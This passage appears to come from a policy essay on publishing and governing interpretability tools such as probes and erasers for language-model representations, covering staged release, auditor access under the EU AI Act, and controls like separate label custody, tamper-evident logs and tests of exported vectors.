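One of the three premises of the argument for publishing openly is that people who want to misuse these methods don't depend on new publications. This is largely true of general methods, because subtracting one group's average representation from another's is simple and well known. It is less true of a fitted probe for a model whose vectors many organisations store, because an attacker who has the probe doesn't need to find labelled examples.

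Another premise, that openness helps defenders find mistakes, has good evidence. Garg needed the original conversations to show that word counts matched TalkTuner's probes, and attacks by other researchers exposed weaknesses in several erasers. The last premise is that the benefits outweigh the harm to people profiled with the published tool. Nobody has measured this. Even if they do, publication could still be unfair, because the harm and the benefits fall on different people.

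In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* called research on model internals "inherently dual-use" but rejected this as a reason to restrict such research. It argues that advances in understanding complex systems have often strengthened both attack and defence, and that openness allows independent scrutiny and replication. But it advises researchers to withhold detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour when the potential harm warrants it, and to work with developers on a fix before publishing failures in deployed models. Its examples mostly concern attackers who get around a model's safeguards. A company that profiles its own users is a different threat, because the developer whom researchers would warn may be the one misusing the tool.

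Staged release means giving a tool or finding to a few people first and to everyone later. It makes sense if the delay gives someone time to reduce the harm and others are unlikely to rediscover the finding in the meantime. Suppose a researcher uses a probe to discover that a hiring platform sends employers vectors that reveal applicants' religion. The platform can stop sending them within days, so the researcher should wait before publishing the probe. A general probing method has no comparable fix, and delaying its release would mostly slow down defenders.

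Controlled access would let vetted auditors examine a model's internals while the public sees only their results. Such access is justified only if auditors can learn something from internals that they couldn't learn from outputs. The steering experiments suggest that they can for hidden sensitivity to race and gender, but Goyal and colleagues found that internals barely improved estimates of the gap between groups. An auditor who only wants to measure unequal acceptance rates therefore has a weak case for access.

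Controlled access also requires someone with the power to demand it. Since the AI omnibus, the EU's AI Office can appoint independent auditors and order companies to provide access to their AI systems and keep relevant data. As Orrick explains, it has exclusive authority over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over those in very large online platforms and search engines. That should cover many of the best-known chatbots. The law doesn't specify whether "access" includes a model's representations. Equality bodies have less power. They can obtain documents through the national authorities that supervise AI products and, if the documents are insufficient, ask those authorities to organise tests of a high-risk system.

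Research groups have more freedom. The AI Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), although privacy law still applies to any personal data they use. A reasonable default would be to publish methods and test results, check fitted probes for likely misuse before release, and keep labelled personal data and individual vectors private. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) lists documenting how others might unintentionally misuse a dataset as one possible way to manage risk. Publishers of probes and erasers could document both unintentional and deliberate misuse of their tools.

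### Practical controls

Organisations that use these tools can limit misuse in several ways, each of which protects against a different harm:

| Control | Harm it addresses | Harm it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate custody of labels | Managers or engineers looking up individuals' ethnicity | Inference of the same attribute with a probe |
| Secure access for auditors | Hidden dependence on an attribute, and leaks of the model or data during an audit | A company that deploys a different system after the audit |
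| Logs of probe use and steering | Secret sorting or steering by staff | Probes run on copied vectors or outside the logged system |
| Testing the exact exported vector | Recipients inferring attributes from stored or shared vectors | Misuse inside the company, and hints in the text itself |
| Showing users what the system infers | Wrong assumptions and unequal treatment that users would not otherwise notice | Attributes the display omits, and people who are not users |

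Separate custody means one team holds the labels while another builds the model. The engineers submit decisions under code numbers and receive only each group's acceptance rate. The custodians also have to refuse requests that would reveal individuals. If an engineer asks how many of 100 applicants belong to a minority and is told 40, then removes one applicant and is told 39, the engineer knows that the removed applicant belongs to it. Minimum group sizes don't prevent this, so the custodians should also reject requests that differ from earlier ones by only a few people.

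Under secure access, the auditor works on the company's computers, runs private probes and steering tests on the deployed model, and takes away only the results. The auditor should choose the test cases and keep them secret until the company has committed to the complete system, including any steering. An oblivious audit can add protection by hiding which answers count.

A useful log would record who read or changed a representation, at which layer, with which direction and for what purpose, because silent steering otherwise leaves no written evidence. A company that controls its own log can delete entries, so an outside party should regularly receive a cryptographic digest that would expose later changes. The AI Office can make companies keep data, which could make such logs valuable in an investigation, but only if the company had already created them.

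Vector tests have to cover the final version of every vector that leaves the system, since removing sensitive information from one vector may leave it fully readable in another. The tests should include nonlinear attackers and compare people with the same task answer. They need labels, so testing for ethnicity in the EU depends on Article 4a or another exception.

The GDPR already gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, which should include any inferences a company has stored about them. Most people couldn't interpret a vector of 5,120 numbers, so a display of inferred traits, like TalkTuner's, would be far more useful. But a job applicant whose résumé a recruiter pastes into a chatbot wouldn't see that display, and needs the employer or an auditor to check what the model does with the résumé.
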